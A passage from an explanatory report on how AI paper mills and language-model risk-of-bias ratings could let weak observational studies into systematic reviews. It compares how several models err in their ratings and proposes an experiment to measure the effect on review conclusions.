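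Suchak and colleagues found 341 papers from the past decade that linked a single predictor, such as a vitamin level, to a single health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The team suspects that paper mills, which sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts to clients, are using AI to produce some of these papers. Their evidence is the timing and similarity of the papers, which doesn't prove that any particular one was produced this way. In *More science friction for less science fiction*, a commentary on the study, Byrne and Stender note that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed processes at some journals.

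Depression was the most popular subject, with 28 papers, each reporting a statistically significant link between depression and some predictor. None corrected for the number of links that other researchers were testing in the same data. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one set of tests and applied a standard correction for false discoveries, only 13 remained significant. Physical activity appears twice among the 28, once in the 13 that remained significant and once in the 15 that did not.

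Even this correction may be too generous, because it counts only published links. The most recent survey had over 700 variables. If a program tested 700 variables unrelated to depression, about 35 would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, which is more than the number of papers. Confounding can explain even the very strong links on the list, which chance can't easily explain. Poor dental health is one of the 13 survivors, but poverty may contribute to both bad teeth and depression, and correcting for multiple testing doesn't remove that confounding.

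Some researchers had also used only part of the data. Fourteen papers examined an index of inflammation calculated from blood counts, and ten left out some of the available years. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. The researchers may have had good reasons, but choosing the years after seeing the results makes it easy to produce a significant finding.

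A model would have trouble rating these papers accurately, because their worst problems aren't visible in any single paper. Most adjust for age, sex, smoking and education, and their data come from a national survey with physical examinations and laboratory tests. A model filling in a checklist could rate a paper highly on all of this. To see the problems, it would need to know that 27 other papers had tested the same condition in the same data, or that more years of data were available than the researchers used.

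Pooling these papers causes another problem, since several may analyse the same people. The usual formula treats every study as independent, so it counts those people more than once. If four papers report the same association in the same participants, pooling them halves the standard error without adding any information. Reviewers are supposed to check for overlapping samples, but a risk-of-bias tool rates one study or result at a time and would not detect them. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 341 papers are in systematic reviews, so their effect on conclusions so far is unknown.

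### Systems that automate most of a review

A review team that has to read every paper can't easily keep up with hundreds of new ones, which limits how many weak studies get into reviews. Automated systems could remove that limit. The best-known is otto-SR, the workflow described in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. It had not been publicly released as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

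In a test on 32,357 citations, otto-SR picked out 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level human researchers. When the team used it to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. After two people checked every discrepancy, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

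This shows that automation can change what reviews conclude, but not that it amplifies weak findings. The changes came from finding more studies and extracting their data. The team reports no analysis of how its risk-of-bias ratings affected the pooled results. Finding more studies helps when they are sound, but when they aren't, the review depends more on those ratings to keep the weak ones out.

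For those ratings, the developers report an AC2 of 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.74 for QUADAS-2 and 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale. They didn't test ROBINS-I. A system with near-perfect agreement on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale could still pass a confounded cohort, since people who fill in that form correctly would pass the velotrine study too. The system would repeat that mistake quickly and on a large scale.

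### How models could reduce the problem

Software can prevent many of the mistakes in published reviews because they are mechanical. A short program can set the overall rating to the worst domain rating, which would have corrected the 18 reviews in Igelström's sample that broke this rule. It can also block the pooling of results at critical risk, accept only the standard four ratings, and require a list of confounders before anyone rates a study. A language model can then write a reason for each rating, which 89% of the reviews in that sample did not give. None of this requires the model to be good at judging bias, although a team could get most of the benefit from an ordinary form with the rules built in.

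Models may also flag problems that people excuse. GPT-5-mini did so in the PFAS test, judging by the specialist's verdicts, though it also raised many false alarms. An automated check like this could make a review's judgments more skeptical than those its writers would have reached on their own.

A conservative model would reduce amplification in another way. Suppose it rates all three sleeping pill cohorts at serious risk of bias. The main analysis might still include all of them and give the wrong answer, but the sensitivity analysis would have no studies left and the GRADE rating would fall to low. Readers would get a warning, but they would lose the correct answer from the two clinic cohorts.

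### Which way do models err?

The tests described in earlier sections point in both directions:

| Test and model | Papers | Main direction of error | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o | Cohorts | Lenient | Missed 11 of 20 high-risk ratings on prognostic factors |
| Xia and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | Cohorts | Lenient | Missed 10 of the same 20 |
| Xia and colleagues, Moonshot | Cohorts | Conservative | Missed 2 of the same 20, with 10 false alarms |
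| Adam and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | PFAS studies | Conservative | Stricter on 33% of ratings, more lenient on 3% |
| Dubey and colleagues, MetaSLR | Lung disease studies | Balanced | Average totals 0.06 stars apart |
| Wang and colleagues, three models | Non-randomised studies | Not in the headline results | Below 41% agreement on the overall rating |
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues, Claude 2 | Trials | Lenient | Chose "low" in 16 of 18 opposite ratings |
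| Rose and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o | Trials | Lenient | 30 lenient errors, 7 conservative |
| Taneri, ChatGPT-4o | Trials | Slightly conservative | 14 lenient errors, 20 conservative |
| Gandhi and colleagues, ChatGPT-o3 | Trials | Conservative | Rated 34% high risk, against 22% and 12% by two human teams |
| Lai, Lin and Liu, o3-mini-high | Trials | Conservative | 26 lenient errors, 48 conservative |

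The three reasoning models in the table (GPT-5-mini, ChatGPT-o3 and o3-mini-high) all leaned towards stricter ratings, while the others leaned in both directions. Newer models may be stricter, but the tests also differ in their papers, prompts and human ratings. The most important gap is that the published headline figures don't show whether the models were too lenient or too strict with ROBINS-I. This matters because GRADE starts observational evidence at high certainty when reviewers use that tool.

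A model can be conservative on average and still fail to give weak studies less weight. ChatGPT-o3 and GPT-5-mini both tended to be conservative, yet they missed many of the studies that people considered high risk. GPT-5-mini often gave strict ratings only because a paper left out a detail.

In the sleeping pill example, suppose a model rates clinic cohort A critical because the paper leaves out several details of its methods, and rates the insurance cohort moderate because it adjusted for a frailty code. One error is conservative and the other is lenient, so the model would look balanced in the table above. But the team would exclude clinic cohort A, and the fixed-effect result from the other two studies would be 1.30 (1.19 to 1.43), which is further from the truth than the 1.24 the team would have got by ignoring the ratings and pooling all the studies.

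A model protects a review by telling sound studies from unsound ones, above all on confounding. None of the tests on observational studies has clearly shown that models can do this. The same model could easily be too strict about reporting and too lenient about confounding, and averaging its errors would hide both problems.

### An experiment that would measure it

No published study seems to have tested whether an observational review's conclusions change when a model's risk-of-bias ratings replace human ones. The 440 tests surveyed in *Large language models for systematic reviews* cover single tasks within a review, and Cochrane's CESAR trial leaves out risk of bias.

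Researchers could test this without doing new reviews. They would collect published meta-analyses of observational studies on questions that a large randomised trial has since answered. For each meta-analysis, they would get risk-of-bias ratings of every study from a trained human team, from a model, and from a person checking the model's answers. A program would then apply the same rules to each set of ratings, excluding results at critical risk, pooling the rest and working out the GRADE level. The researchers should also run a version with no ratings, because the published reviews often ignored their own. Only the ratings would differ, so any difference in the conclusions would come from them.

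A simple measure of amplification for each review is:

shift = |ln P(model)| − |ln P(human)|

P is the pooled risk ratio under each set of ratings, and a positive shift means that the model's ratings produce a larger effect. If the human team excluded the insurance cohort from the sleeping pill review and the model kept it, the shift would be 0.218 − 0.020, or about 0.20. The researchers should also compare each pooled result with the trial's result, because bias can hide a real effect, and a model that made the effects smaller would still do harm if it moved them away from the trial results.

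The experiment would need to be fairly large, since most ratings won't change a conclusion. Suppose the model's ratings produce a shift of 0.20 in one review out of ten and no shift in the rest. The average shift would be 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the researchers would need about 70 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding 70 questions with both a meta-analysis of observational studies and a good later trial would probably be the hardest part.

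To measure shared errors, the researchers could have several human teams and several runs of one model rate the same studies, including some papers edited to remove the adjustment for the main confounder. They could then count how often all the human teams missed the problem and how often all the runs did. To measure the effect of volume, they could add formulaic papers like those based on NHANES data to each review and count how many passed under each set of ratings. Finally, they could calculate the GRADE level starting from both high and low, to find out how much of any increase in certainty came from the model's ratings and how much from starting observational evidence at high.
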